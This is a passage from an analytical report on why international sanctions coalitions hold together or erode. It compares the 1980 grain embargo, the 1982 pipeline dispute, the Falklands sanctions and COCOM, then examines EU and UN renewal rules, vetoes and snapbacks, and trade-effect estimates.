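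Those seven episodes involve only two countries. The ratings in the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions* are also as of 1 January 2014, before Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. Including that agreement might improve the record on coercion, but it would not show that sanctions had denied Iran the technology. The UN's better record against terrorist groups is therefore a poor guide to how well a coalition could keep a technology from a determined state.

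## Case histories of four Cold War coalitions

A history of a single coalition can include details the datasets leave out, such as whether a government ever joined, when it loosened its measures and what it gained by doing so. Dates can also rule out some explanations, because events after a government left can't have caused it to leave. But a history can't show what would have happened otherwise, and the reasons governments give for leaving are often excuses.

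The four coalitions are useful to compare because they involved many of the same governments. Three formed and ended between 1980 and 1982, and the fourth, COCOM, operated throughout that period.

### The grain embargo, 1980–81

In October 1979 the United States agreed to let the Soviet Union buy up to 25 million tonnes of wheat and corn over the following year. On 4 January 1980 President Carter cut this to the 8 million tonnes that an earlier agreement guaranteed. The Soviet Union had to replace the other 17 million tonnes or do without them.

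Accounts differ on whether Argentina ever agreed not to replace the blocked grain. In Drezner's account, it joined the other exporters' pledge but soon left to get a higher price. Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, reports that Argentina dissented at a meeting on 12 January, where Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to "directly or indirectly replace" the grain. Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues (1983), in *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the US International Trade Commission, also report that Argentina did not agree to limit its sales. Gilbert, in *From Condemnation to Conformity*, links the refusal to Argentine anger at the Carter administration's sanctions over human rights.

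Cochrane wrote within the year and the Trade Commission's study supports his account, so Argentina probably never joined. This weakens the embargo as an example of contagion. If the other exporters knew Argentina was out when they made their pledge, they were willing to join without it, and its absence alone can't explain why they later sold more. Argentina's profits may still have tempted them, as the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued.

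The trade figures that Lipovsky and colleagues compiled show who replaced the American grain.

| Soviet grain imports (million tonnes) | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.4 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Argentina | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Australia | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Other suppliers | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 27.9 | 38.2 |

Canada had promised restraint, but its grain sales to the Soviet Union rose in 1980 by almost as much as Argentina's, which had made no such promise. Australia's sales rose too, though it had far more wheat to sell that year, and its total wheat exports more than doubled between the 1978/79 and 1979/80 crop years. It is hard to say whether Canada or Australia broke its word, because a promise not to replace American grain sets no limit in tonnes.

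The United States was also loosening its own measures. According to Cochrane, it told grain companies on 18 June 1980 that informal controls on their sales of other countries' grain to the Soviet Union no longer applied. By 1 July, Canada, Australia and the European Community had made new sales for the coming year. Argentina had signed a five-year agreement to supply 4 million tonnes of corn and sorghum and 500,000 tonnes of soybeans annually.

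Drezner cites record Soviet grain imports of 31 million tonnes in 1980 as a sign that the coalition failed. That figure matches Cochrane's data for July 1979 to June 1980. About half of the grain was American, and most of the American grain was delivered before the embargo began. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the Soviet Union would have imported 37.5 million tonnes without the embargo. In the first half of 1980, the embargo kept out about 12 million tonnes of American grain, and other suppliers replaced about half of that amount.

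The embargo had some effect at first. Soviet ports became congested, transport costs rose, and meat production on state and collective farms was 4 per cent lower in the first eight months of 1980 than a year earlier, although a poor harvest was partly to blame. According to GAO's *Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (1981), the Soviet Union made up much of the loss by using its reserves and importing more meat and soybeans. GAO also considered close monitoring unfeasible, because grain from different countries is interchangeable and a cargo unloaded at a northern European port could continue east by rail or barge, where American officials had no jurisdiction. The Department of Agriculture expected the Soviet Union to import about as much grain in 1980–81 as it could handle.

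The administration spent heavily to protect American farmers. It took over the exporters' Soviet contracts, losing $475 million when it resold them, and bought grain directly from farmers. Corn and wheat prices were back above their pre-embargo levels by early February, but wheat then fell and did not return to that level until September. Members of the Trade Commission disagreed about whether the embargo had lowered farm prices. Abbott, Paarlberg and Patterson (1988) point out in *Supplier Substitutability by Importers* that estimates of the embargo's effect on trade depend on the choice of model.

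Farmers turned against the embargo anyway. Press clippings in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *USSR* file record their complaint that they were bearing the losses while Argentina and others filled the gap. In July 1980 the Republican convention demanded an immediate end to the embargo, and in September the Senate voted to block money for enforcing it. Reagan had promised during his campaign to lift the embargo, and he did so on 24 April 1981.

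Paarlberg compared the embargo to a chain with three links. The sender had to control its own exports, other exporters had to keep from replacing them, and the shortage had to cause the intended harm inside the Soviet Union. If any link broke, the embargo would fail. By autumn 1980 he thought the second link was breaking and doubted that the third would have held.

A grain embargo was also hard to repeat. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* predicted that the Soviet Union would diversify its suppliers within two or three years. The American share of Soviet wheat and coarse grain imports fell from 74 per cent in 1978/79 to 19 per cent in 1982/83, well after the embargo had ended. Congress made another embargo harder by requiring compensation for farmers in many cases and, from 1983, by protecting most export contracts already signed for delivery within 270 days.

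### The pipeline dispute, 1982

The United States next targeted a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. West German, French, Italian and British firms had contracts to supply pipes, turbines and compressors. Their governments wanted the jobs during a recession, and several also wanted the gas so they would depend less on Middle Eastern oil.

After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline. Caterpillar lost an order for pipe-laying machines to Komatsu of Japan. The European Community did much less. In March 1982 it reduced its import quotas for some Soviet goods, and it exempted Greece from the reduction.

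On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. This threatened the whole project, because many of the turbines used rotors designed by General Electric. In July France told its companies to honour their contracts, and Britain ordered British firms to do the same under a law against foreign interference in trade. West Germany and Italy also supported their exporters. From late August the United States began to deny American oil and gas technology to firms that had shipped equipment, starting with the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries.

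Reagan lifted the restrictions on 13 November and announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied being party to any such agreement. Gas from Siberia began to reach France in early 1984.

The allies opposed the policy itself and had never agreed to stop the pipeline, so calling this a failure of enforcement would be misleading. A New York Times column of July 1980, also in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library file, reported that European governments and industrialists already thought it a serious mistake to cut economic ties with Moscow. The dispute fits the spatial model of Miers and Morgan, in which coalitions fail because their members want different things.

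The pipeline case is harder to reconcile with the idea that a credible threat will win partners. The United States carried out its threat against European companies, and their governments still refused to cooperate. The penalties evidently mattered less to them than the contracts, the gas and the principle that American law did not apply on their territory.

Another explanation is Martin's argument that the country leading sanctions wins partners by accepting visible costs. In 1982 the United States asked its allies to give up industrial contracts while it sold the Soviet Union 12.5 million tonnes of grain, up from 7.3 million in 1980. European governments noticed, and the United States largely failed to persuade them that the two kinds of trade were different.

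### The Falklands sanctions, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The next day the Security Council adopted Resolution 502, which demanded that Argentina withdraw but did not order sanctions. Britain banned Argentine imports and asked its partners in the European Community to do the same. In *The sanctions against Argentina in spring 1982*, de Merlo (2024) describes the Community's response as a sign of its growing importance in foreign affairs, a decade before its members signed a treaty on a common foreign policy.

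The Community's import ban took effect on 16 April and was due to expire on 17 May. It exempted goods under existing contracts, which made the first month cheaper for importers. Australia, Canada and New Zealand took similar action, and the United States added narrower measures on 30 April.

The members found it harder to stay united once people began to die. On 2 May a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 men. Ireland, which was neutral, called for an end to the sanctions. Italy had close ties to Argentina because many Argentines were of Italian descent. When the ban came up for renewal on 17 May, both countries dropped out, and the rest renewed it for only a week. Denmark stayed in but applied the ban through its own law, because it disputed the Community's right to impose sanctions. On 24 May the remaining members extended the ban indefinitely. They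 lifted it about a week after Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June.

During the same weeks, Britain was blocking an increase in Community farm prices to try to get a larger refund of its budget contributions. On 18 May, a day after the one-week renewal, the other members outvoted Britain on farm prices, ignoring a long-standing custom that let a government veto decisions affecting its vital interests. A week later they agreed on a refund for 1982, around the time they made the sanctions open-ended.

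Martin argues that the Community helped Britain hold its coalition together because it linked sanctions to other issues its members cared about. A government that abandoned Britain over Argentina could expect trouble in negotiations over farm prices or the budget. This differs from the reassurance that Drezner emphasises, because the Community allowed members to bargain across issues as well as meet.

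A simpler explanation also fits the timing. British troops landed on the islands on 21 May, so by 24 May the other governments had reason to expect a short war. They may have thought an indefinite ban would interrupt their trade for only a few more weeks. Both influences could have contributed, and we can't tell from the order of events how much each did.

No other government followed Italy and Ireland when they left, which does not fit the theory of contagion well. It does fit the view that membership of an institution makes governments less sensitive to others' departures. The short renewals seem to have given Italy and Ireland an easy date on which to leave, but also to have helped keep hesitant governments in, since they had to commit for only a week at a time.

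The coalition lasted until Argentina withdrew from the Falklands, but military defeat caused the withdrawal. Argentina was better prepared for sanctions because it had gained more than any other country from ignoring the earlier grain embargo against the Soviet Union. It sold the Soviet Union 10.5 million tonnes of grain in 1981, so it had a large customer outside the coalition.

### COCOM, 1949–94

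COCOM outlasted the other coalitions by decades. The United States and its West European allies set it up in late 1949, and Japan joined in 1952. By the end it had 17 members, including almost all of NATO. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Members met in Paris and decided unanimously which arms, nuclear materials and industrial goods to keep from communist states. Each government then enforced the decisions on its own exporters.

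COCOM's history is much less smooth than its single top score for cooperation in HSE suggests. European governments wanted to revive their trade with the East, so members cut the lists substantially in 1954 and 1958. During the Korean War, members had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra controls on China in May 1957 after failing to get American agreement, and most other members soon did the same. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971.

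This was contagion, but it stopped once the other members had lowered their controls on China to the level that already applied to the Soviet Union, and the committee survived. A coalition may be less likely to collapse when members reject one level of restriction if they have already agreed on a lower one.

Exceptions also made membership easier to bear. A government could ask to sell a listed item for civilian use, and the other members would usually agree. In the 1970s the United States became the heaviest user of this procedure. After the invasion of Afghanistan, and for most of the 1980s, it blocked exceptions for significant sales to the Soviet Union. The procedure weakened the embargo, but it gave governments a legal alternative to leaving or cheating.

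Some firms violated COCOM's export controls. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to COCOM in 1985, but Japan's trade ministry accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The case became public only in 1987, after American pressure. Congress then restricted both companies' access to the American market, and Japan tightened its export law and hired more inspectors. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because its submarines had already been getting quieter.

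The Toshiba case fits Bapat and Kwon's model, in which governments keep the law in place but are reluctant to enforce it against their own firms. It also shows the limits of an institution that relies on its members to investigate themselves.

COCOM ended mainly because its purpose disappeared. Members shortened the lists as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, and after the Soviet Union broke up they wanted to trade with Russia and help it reform. They dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each government decide on its own exports, and the others have no veto.

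### Comparing the four

| | Grain embargo | Pipeline dispute | Falklands sanctions | COCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to secondary senders | Lost sales to a buyer offering high prices | Major contracts, jobs and gas supplies | Some imports for about two months | Usually modest, because the lists were limited and allowed exceptions |
| Substitutes for the target | Plentiful grain from other exporters | European equipment | Other export markets, including the Soviet Union | Few for the most advanced technology |
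| Institutional setting | None beyond a joint pledge | American law imposed on unwilling allies | European Community | Informal committee deciding unanimously |
| Aim | To punish the Soviet Union and press it to leave Afghanistan | To punish the Soviet Union over Poland and hinder the pipeline | To make Argentina withdraw | To deny communist states military technology |
| First defection | Argentina refused after 8 days; others had made new sales within six months | Allies never joined; France openly defied the ban within five weeks | 31 days | About seven years, over China |

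The grain embargo fits the prisoners' dilemma better than contagion. Each exporter could earn more by selling while the others held back, and Argentina did so from the start. COCOM doesn't fit well with the claim that pressure to leave builds steadily with time. Its members pressed for shorter lists of restricted goods, but they relieved much of that pressure by changing the rules and stayed in the committee.

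Institutions seem to have helped in the two coalitions that lasted until they were no longer needed. But the Falklands coalition only had to last two months, and COCOM controlled goods that few outside suppliers could replace. Cost, the availability of substitutes and institutional backing varied together, so these four cases can't establish which mattered most. Institutions are also not always enough, since the great powers gradually became less willing to enforce the Security Council's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s.

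In the first half of 1982, France banned imports from Argentina and kept to COCOM's strategic controls, but that July it told its companies to defy the American pipeline embargo. Its general loyalty to its allies had hardly changed in those months. The policies differed in how much France stood to lose by taking part and in whether it had agreed to them.

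## Renewal votes, expiry dates and vetoes in EU and UN sanctions

Italy and Ireland left the Falklands sanctions in May 1982, on the day the import ban came up for renewal. Any sanctions agreement needs a rule for what happens when its members can't agree, and that rule can determine how long the sanctions last even if no government changes its mind about the target.

### Three defaults

Some sanctions, including the EU's economic sanctions on Russia, lapse on a set date unless members renew them unanimously. One sentence in a legal act sets the expiry date for the Russia sanctions. The Council of the EU (2026) last rewrote it on 25 June 2026 to read "This Decision shall apply until 31 July 2027." The Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments meet, must vote unanimously to extend the date. A single vote against renewal blocks it, but an abstention doesn't. The regulation that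 puts the trade and financial measures into effect needs only a qualified majority, as Portal Obronny's *22. pakiet unijnych sankcji wobec Moskwy* explains, but it can't replace the unanimous decision.

Under the opposite default, sanctions stay in force until the members agree to end them. The UN's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date, so lifting them required a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this power the "reverse veto".

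Under the third default, which applies after senders have granted relief, sanctions return unless the members agree to keep them off. Diplomats call this a snapback, and the Security Council adopted one for Iran in 2015.

| Default | What one determined member can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless all renew | End the sanctions | EU economic sanctions on Russia |
| Stay until all agree to end them | Keep the sanctions | UN sanctions on Iraq from 1990 |
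| Return unless all agree to keep them off | Bring the sanctions back | UN sanctions on Iran, 2015 to 2025 |

Suppose each of 27 members independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a renewal. The chance that none does is 0.98<sup>27</sup>, or 58 per cent, so the renewal fails 42 per cent of the time, even though each member is almost certain to support it.

Now suppose that the same 27 members have sanctions with no expiry date, and that each member has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to end them. The probability that all 27 will agree to do so is only 0.9<sup>27</sup>, or 6 per cent. These unpopular sanctions therefore survive 94 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the popular ones.

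The permanent members matter most for a snapback in the Security Council. If each of the five independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting the sanctions back, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>).

The target will also court different governments depending on the default. If sanctions lapse unless renewed, it needs to win over only the most reluctant sender. If they stay until lifted, it has to satisfy the most hostile one, and may see little point in a concession that pleases only the others. A snapback clause makes hostile senders more willing to grant relief, because they can reverse it. But companies may be slow to return to a market that could close again within weeks.

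### Twenty-three renewals

The EU adopted its economic sanctions on Russia on 31 July 2014 for one year and then renewed them for six months at a time. In June 2026 it renewed them for twelve months, the first extension of that length (Pakhnyuk 2026, *EU leaders agree to 12-month extension of Russia sanctions*). The sanctions reached 23 expiry dates between July 2015 and July 2026, and the Council renewed them in time for every one. If each renewal had had a 42 per cent chance of failing, the chance of 23 successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 250,000.

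The main flaw in that calculation is the assumption that governments decide independently. If the same events led all 27 governments to agree or block together, each government's 2 per cent chance of blocking would make the renewal fail only 2 per cent of the time. If no two governments ever wanted to block at the same time, it would fail 54 per cent of the time.

European governments do respond to the same events. Drezner notes in *Lose-Lose* that the EU became more willing to impose sanctions in 2014 only after Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was shot down. Governments also watch one another, and several may dislike a renewal without any of them wanting to cast the only vote against it.

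The same few countries have also objected repeatedly. If 26 members would never block a renewal and one has a 42 per cent chance of doing so, the renewal is as likely to fail as in the original example, but the other members know whom to bargain with. The objector often wants something other than an end to the sanctions, and it would lose its bargaining power if they ended.

Each renewal may have carried some risk of failure, despite the unbroken record. If we treat the 23 renewals as independent trials, the record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a failure rate of up to 12 per cent per renewal. At that rate, if the 27 members acted independently, each would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of blocking a given renewal.

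### What objectors obtained

In recent years the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, repeatedly threatened to delay or block renewals to win concessions, according to Pakhnyuk. Other governments have also held up renewals or new sanctions, and some got something in return for their consent.

| Date | Government | What it held up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Italy | Renewal of economic sanctions | A short delay for discussion |
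| May–June 2022 | Hungary | New sanctions, including an oil embargo | An exemption for oil arriving by pipeline; the head of the Russian Orthodox Church stayed off the list |
| January 2025 | Hungary | Renewal of economic sanctions | A statement by the European Commission on energy security |
| March 2025 | Hungary | Renewal of sanctions on individuals | The Council dropped four people from the list |
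| June–July 2025 | Slovakia | New sanctions | Written assurances from the Commission about the end of Russian gas imports |

The exemption for pipeline oil was by far the largest of these concessions, and Hungary won it by holding up new sanctions. Blocking a new measure is less drastic than blocking a renewal, because the existing sanctions stay in place, so the threat is more believable. Five episodes are too few to establish a pattern, but in this case members clearly narrowed the measures to keep the coalition together.

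Orbán dissented openly when the consequences were smaller. From March 2025 he refused to sign the conclusions on Ukraine that EU leaders issue at their summits. The leaders published texts without him, and one from March 2026, quoted by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), had the support of only 25 of the 27. Yet in the same period the Council twice renewed the economic sanctions with Hungary's consent (Council of the EU, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2025; EEAS, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*). Refusing to sign a summit text carried little risk, but ending the sanctions would have brought Hungary into open conflict with governments whose money and votes it needed on other matters. This fits the theory that membership of an organisation holds reluctant governments in a coalition, though Hungary's consent may also have depended on what it received in return.

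Until June 2026, an objector had five renewal deadlines a year to use. Besides the economic sanctions, the EU keeps asset freezes and travel bans on more than 2,500 people and organisations. EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* records that these were renewed for six months, to 15 March 2026. Restrictions connected with the annexation of Crimea expire separately, once a year.

Orbán had also blocked one-year renewals of the economic sanctions, according to Bluewin's *EU Extends Sanctions Against Russia for the First Time by Twelve Months*. After he lost the 2026 election, his successor, Péter Magyar, agreed to a one-year renewal, and all 27 leaders supported the conclusions on Ukraine.

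The longer term halves the number of votes. If the risk of failure per vote is at the upper limit of 12 per cent, sanctions have a 27 per cent chance of surviving five years of six-monthly renewals and a 52 per cent chance of surviving five annual ones. This assumes the risk per vote stays the same, but an objector may ask for more when the next opportunity is a year away. Objectors also remain after the change of government in Hungary. Bulgaria was blocking the next set of new sanctions when the leaders agreed on the renewal, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026).

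### A majority rule for the frozen assets

The most important thing at stake in each renewal was the freeze on the assets of Russia's central bank. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Drezner writes that the coordination between Europe and the United States surprised Russian officials. About €210 billion of the reserves was in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Because the freeze was part of the economic sanctions, a single vote against a renewal could have released the money.

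On 12 December 2025 the Council moved the freeze onto a different legal basis. It used Article 122 of the EU's main operating treaty, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority, to ban any transfer of the assets back to Russia. The ban has no six-monthly expiry date. It passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

A qualified majority normally means at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal requires at least four members to oppose it. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of opposing a proposal, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one will, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance that four or more will.

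No single member can now release the assets, or keep them frozen for ever, against the wishes of the rest. An offer to release them in bargaining with Russia is more believable when one hostile government can't block it.

Hungary objected that the Council had used an economic emergency power to get around the rule that foreign policy requires unanimity. The Council argued that returning such a sum to Russia would seriously damage the European economy. That argument is plausible for the central bank's assets, but it would be much harder to apply to a ban on selling luxury goods, for example, so the change doesn't make it easy to put every sanction under majority rule.

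Other organisations began with less demanding rules. The African Union's Peace and Security Council usually adopts sanctions unanimously but needs only a two-thirds majority, according to Mertens in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*. Majority voting binds members in a different way from the one described in Drezner's theory of coalitions. An organisation that requires unanimity has to persuade or pay a reluctant member, while one that votes by majority can outvote that member but then has to rely on a government that opposed the measure to enforce it. Enforcement is easy for the frozen assets, because they are mostly in one institution in one country. It would be harder for an export ban that 27 customs services have to enforce.

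### The United States eases its measures

EU sanctions law binds all 27 member governments, but no others. Drezner wrote early in 2024 that Western cooperation against Russia had been robust, but neither global nor "institutionalized to any degree". His claim about institutionalization is too strong for the EU itself, but it fairly describes cooperation between the EU and the United States. US sanctions rest largely on presidential emergency powers, and a president can relax most of them without an ally's consent.

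On 9 October 2026, President Trump announced a deal with President Putin for Russia to supply diesel, and suspended US sanctions on the fuel to lower energy prices before the midterm elections, according to Arab News' *EU says lifting diesel sanctions gives Russia ‘revenues to wage war’*. A year earlier, he had tightened sanctions on Russia by adding its two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. Energy experts cited in Vanguardia's *El diésel ruso aumenta las tensiones entre Washington y Europa* estimated that the diesel deal could bring Russia about $4 billion.

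The United States has also relaxed its measures on Lukoil through temporary licences. One allows buyers to negotiate for the company's foreign assets but not to complete a purchase. Berliner Zeitung's *Russischer Ölkonzern Lukoil* (2026) reported that the talks had been extended to 21 November, and Standart's *САЩ с ново решение за "Лукойл* (2026) reported a further extension to 19 December. Meanwhile, the Treasury extended another waiver into the next year, according to Fitzgerald's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026). The sanctions on Lukoil remain in law and apply again in full if the Treasury lets these licences expire.

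Other senders did not follow. Britain and Germany said they would keep their sanctions. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said Europe would not ease the pressure, and EU foreign ministers complained that the deal undermined transatlantic unity, according to Euronews' *EU decries Trump-Putin diesel deal, insists sanctions will continue* (2026). On 12 October the ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, the largest single expansion since the invasion, although they had planned these listings before Trump's announcement (Meduza, *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia*, 2026). On 16 November they added 145 more. The EU aimed to approve a further package by Christmas, according to UNN's *The EU will present its 22nd package of sanctions against Russia*.

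In the earlier threshold example, the ad hoc coalition collapsed when its most committed member left. That did not happen here, at least in the first weeks. The United States had only partly loosened its measures, and by 2026 European governments, with a war on their own continent, may have been more committed than Washington. Timing also helped, because the EU's economic sanctions already ran until 31 July 2027 and no reluctant government could cite the American decision as a reason to let them lapse that autumn.

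A few weeks is too short to test for contagion, which took months to appear in the grain embargo. Adding names to a list also costs European economies much less than giving up trade. The next renewal will provide better evidence, particularly if European companies are by then watching American competitors return to the Russian market.

### One veto on Mali, another on North Korea

Two Russian vetoes in the Security Council, seven months apart, had different effects because the measures had different defaults. The sanctions on Mali expired unless the Council renewed them every year. On 30 August 2023, thirteen members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, so the sanctions ended the next day.

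The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 over its nuclear tests. They have no expiry date, so Russia could not end them alone. But the mandate of the panel of experts that investigated violations had to be renewed every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, as in the Mali vote. The panel closed at the end of April. Before the vote, Russia had argued for putting the sanctions themselves under annual review, which would have given it regular opportunities to bargain over them.

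Russia had a direct interest in using its veto to end the investigations. North Korea was supplying it with large amounts of artillery for the war in Ukraine, as Drezner describes, even though the sanctions banned North Korea from exporting arms. Russia had voted for these sanctions and was still bound by them, but the UN did not prevent it from breaking them or from removing the people who reported on it.

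In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team's first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Another, published in October, covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers abroad.

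No opponent of the sanctions belongs to the new team, so none can close it. The team also doesn't have to negotiate its findings with Russian and Chinese experts, as the old panel did. But it has no UN mandate, so governments outside it have no duty to answer its questions and can more easily dismiss its reports as the view of one side. Those governments include China, North Korea's main trading partner. It is unusual for an ad hoc coalition to monitor sanctions that the UN still formally requires every state to enforce.

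### Iran and the snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the Security Council's Resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions, but it included a way to restore them. Any of the other parties could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep the agreement. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

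This arrangement kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions on Iran, as they could have under the ordinary rule. The vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, so Britain, France or the United States could each bring the sanctions back with a veto.

The clause itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany gave notice under it on 28 August, seven weeks before that date. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, with nine against and two abstaining. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

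The two governments rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had no right to use the clause because they had not kept their own side of the agreement or followed its procedure for disputes. On 18 October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the UN's restrictions had ended with it. The EU had restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback. Some states now treat the UN sanctions as legally binding, while others disregard them.

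Something similar had happened in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to use the same clause two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members denied that it still had the right, and most governments carried on as if nothing had changed. An automatic rule can remove the need for a vote, but other governments still have to accept that its use is valid.

International organisations depend on their members to enforce sanctions, as Mertens points out. The restored measures include restrictions on arms sales to and from Iran, and Russia had already been buying Iranian weapons and making Iranian-designed drones under licence. The old resolutions also provide for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts, but such committees decide by consensus among all 15 members of the Council, so Russia and China can obstruct the monitoring of compliance even though they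 could not stop the sanctions from returning.

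## Trade records and opinion surveys: erosion while sanctions stay in force

The EU has renewed its economic sanctions on Russia every time they were due to expire, but the renewals don't show how much trade the sanctions still prevent. Customs officers may check fewer cargoes, or the target may find new suppliers, while the law stays the same. Trade records can reveal some of these changes, and opinion polls can show whether voters are turning against sanctions that their governments still support.

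### Estimating the trade that would have happened

Trade between two countries can fall for many reasons besides sanctions, so economists have to estimate what it would have been without them. They usually do this with a gravity model. The name comes from physics, because trade increases with the size of two economies and decreases with the distance between them. A common version is

ln *Y*<sub>ijt</sub> = β*S*<sub>ijt</sub> + π<sub>it</sub> + χ<sub>jt</sub> + τ<sub>ij</sub> + error

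Here *Y* is country *i*'s exports to country *j* in year *t*, and *S* is 1 if there are sanctions between them and 0 otherwise. The term π covers anything that affects all of *i*'s exports that year, χ covers anything that affects all of *j*'s imports, and τ covers lasting features of the pair, such as distance. Sanctions change trade by a proportion of e<sup>β</sup> − 1.

Suppose country A sanctions a target and country B doesn't. Both also sell to a third country that nobody sanctions.

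| Exports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A to the third country | 100 | 120 |
| B to the third country | 100 | 120 |
| B to the target | 100 | 90 |
| A to the target | 100 | 45 |

A and B did equally well in the third country, so without sanctions A's sales to the target should have fallen by 10 per cent, as B's did, to 90. They were 45, so the sanctions halved them.

Now suppose B took over some of A's customers and sold the target 135 instead of 90. The same calculation would predict sales of 135 for A, so A's actual sales of 45 would look like a 67 per cent reduction, although A sold as much as in the previous example. A real model compares many more countries, which weakens this distortion, but its estimates are still relative to trade that the sanctions may have changed.

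### How the effect changes with time

If enforcement usually decayed, the effect of sanctions on trade should shrink while they are in force. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) and *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) both used the GSDB to follow this effect over time and found the opposite.

| | Dai and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
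|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions begin | Trade is already falling | No significant change |
| While they are in force | The effect grows with time | Trade is 58% lower on average, and the effect seems stronger after about five years |
| After senders lift them | Trade stays depressed, recovering over about eight years | Trade recovers within about a year on average, but hardly at all after long sanctions |

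Kwon and colleagues studied 795 country pairs under complete trade sanctions that senders had lifted before 2019. They estimated a separate effect for each group of pairs whose sanctions began and ended in the same years, then averaged the results. The conventional method assumes that all sanctions have the same effect, and it finds a reduction in trade of only 38 per cent in the same data. Kwon and colleagues show that the conventional method gives too much weight to sanctions with small effects, and that its estimate partly reflects what happened after senders lifted the sanctions.

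However, the standard error of the 58 per cent estimate implies a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 19 to 78 per cent, which includes the older estimate. The figure for trade after sanctions are lifted is just as uncertain, and could be anywhere from 30 per cent below the old level to 65 per cent above it.

The difference in method can't fully explain why the two studies disagree about recovery. When Kwon and colleagues applied the conventional method to their own data, they found trade about 34 per cent above its old level after sanctions were lifted, whereas Dai and colleagues found that trade stayed below its old level for years. The sanctions and years each study chose must matter too.

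The average effect could grow with age even if enforcement never gets stricter, because senders may lift lax embargoes sooner than strict ones. Suppose half of all embargoes are lax and cut trade by 30 per cent, while the other half are strict and cut it by 80 per cent. The average reduction is 55 per cent at first. If senders lift all the lax embargoes within five years, the average rises to 80 per cent without any change in enforcement. The later estimates also depend on very few cases. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, 39 per cent of the yearly observations under sanctions come from a single group of country pairs whose sanctions all lasted 14 years.

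Kwon and colleagues also tested for decay more directly. If governments quietly stopped enforcing sanctions before lifting them, trade should begin to recover before the formal end. They compared the last two years under sanctions and found that sanctions had almost the same effect on trade in both. In a second test, trade in the final year was about 45 per cent higher than expected, but the margin of error runs from 27 per cent below the expected level to almost three times that level. These results show no clear sign of a late lapse, but the tests could easily have missed one, and comparing the last two years would not reveal a decline that began earlier.

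Even complete sanctions left much trade in place. Kwon and colleagues suggest that some coalition members may obtain waivers while others may not fully enforce the ban. Either could happen from the first day, as with the sanctions on Italy in 1935, so the remaining trade isn't evidence that a coalition has decayed.

### Why long sanctions leave a mark

Trade recovered after sanctions that lasted six years or less, in some cases exceeding its old level, but mostly stayed lower after longer ones. In *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force*, a summary for Germany's central bank, Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) explain that business relationships deteriorate and companies permanently move their supply chains to other countries. Recovery tends to be quicker if both countries belonged to the World Trade Organization before the sanctions, perhaps because its rules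 make trade policy more predictable.

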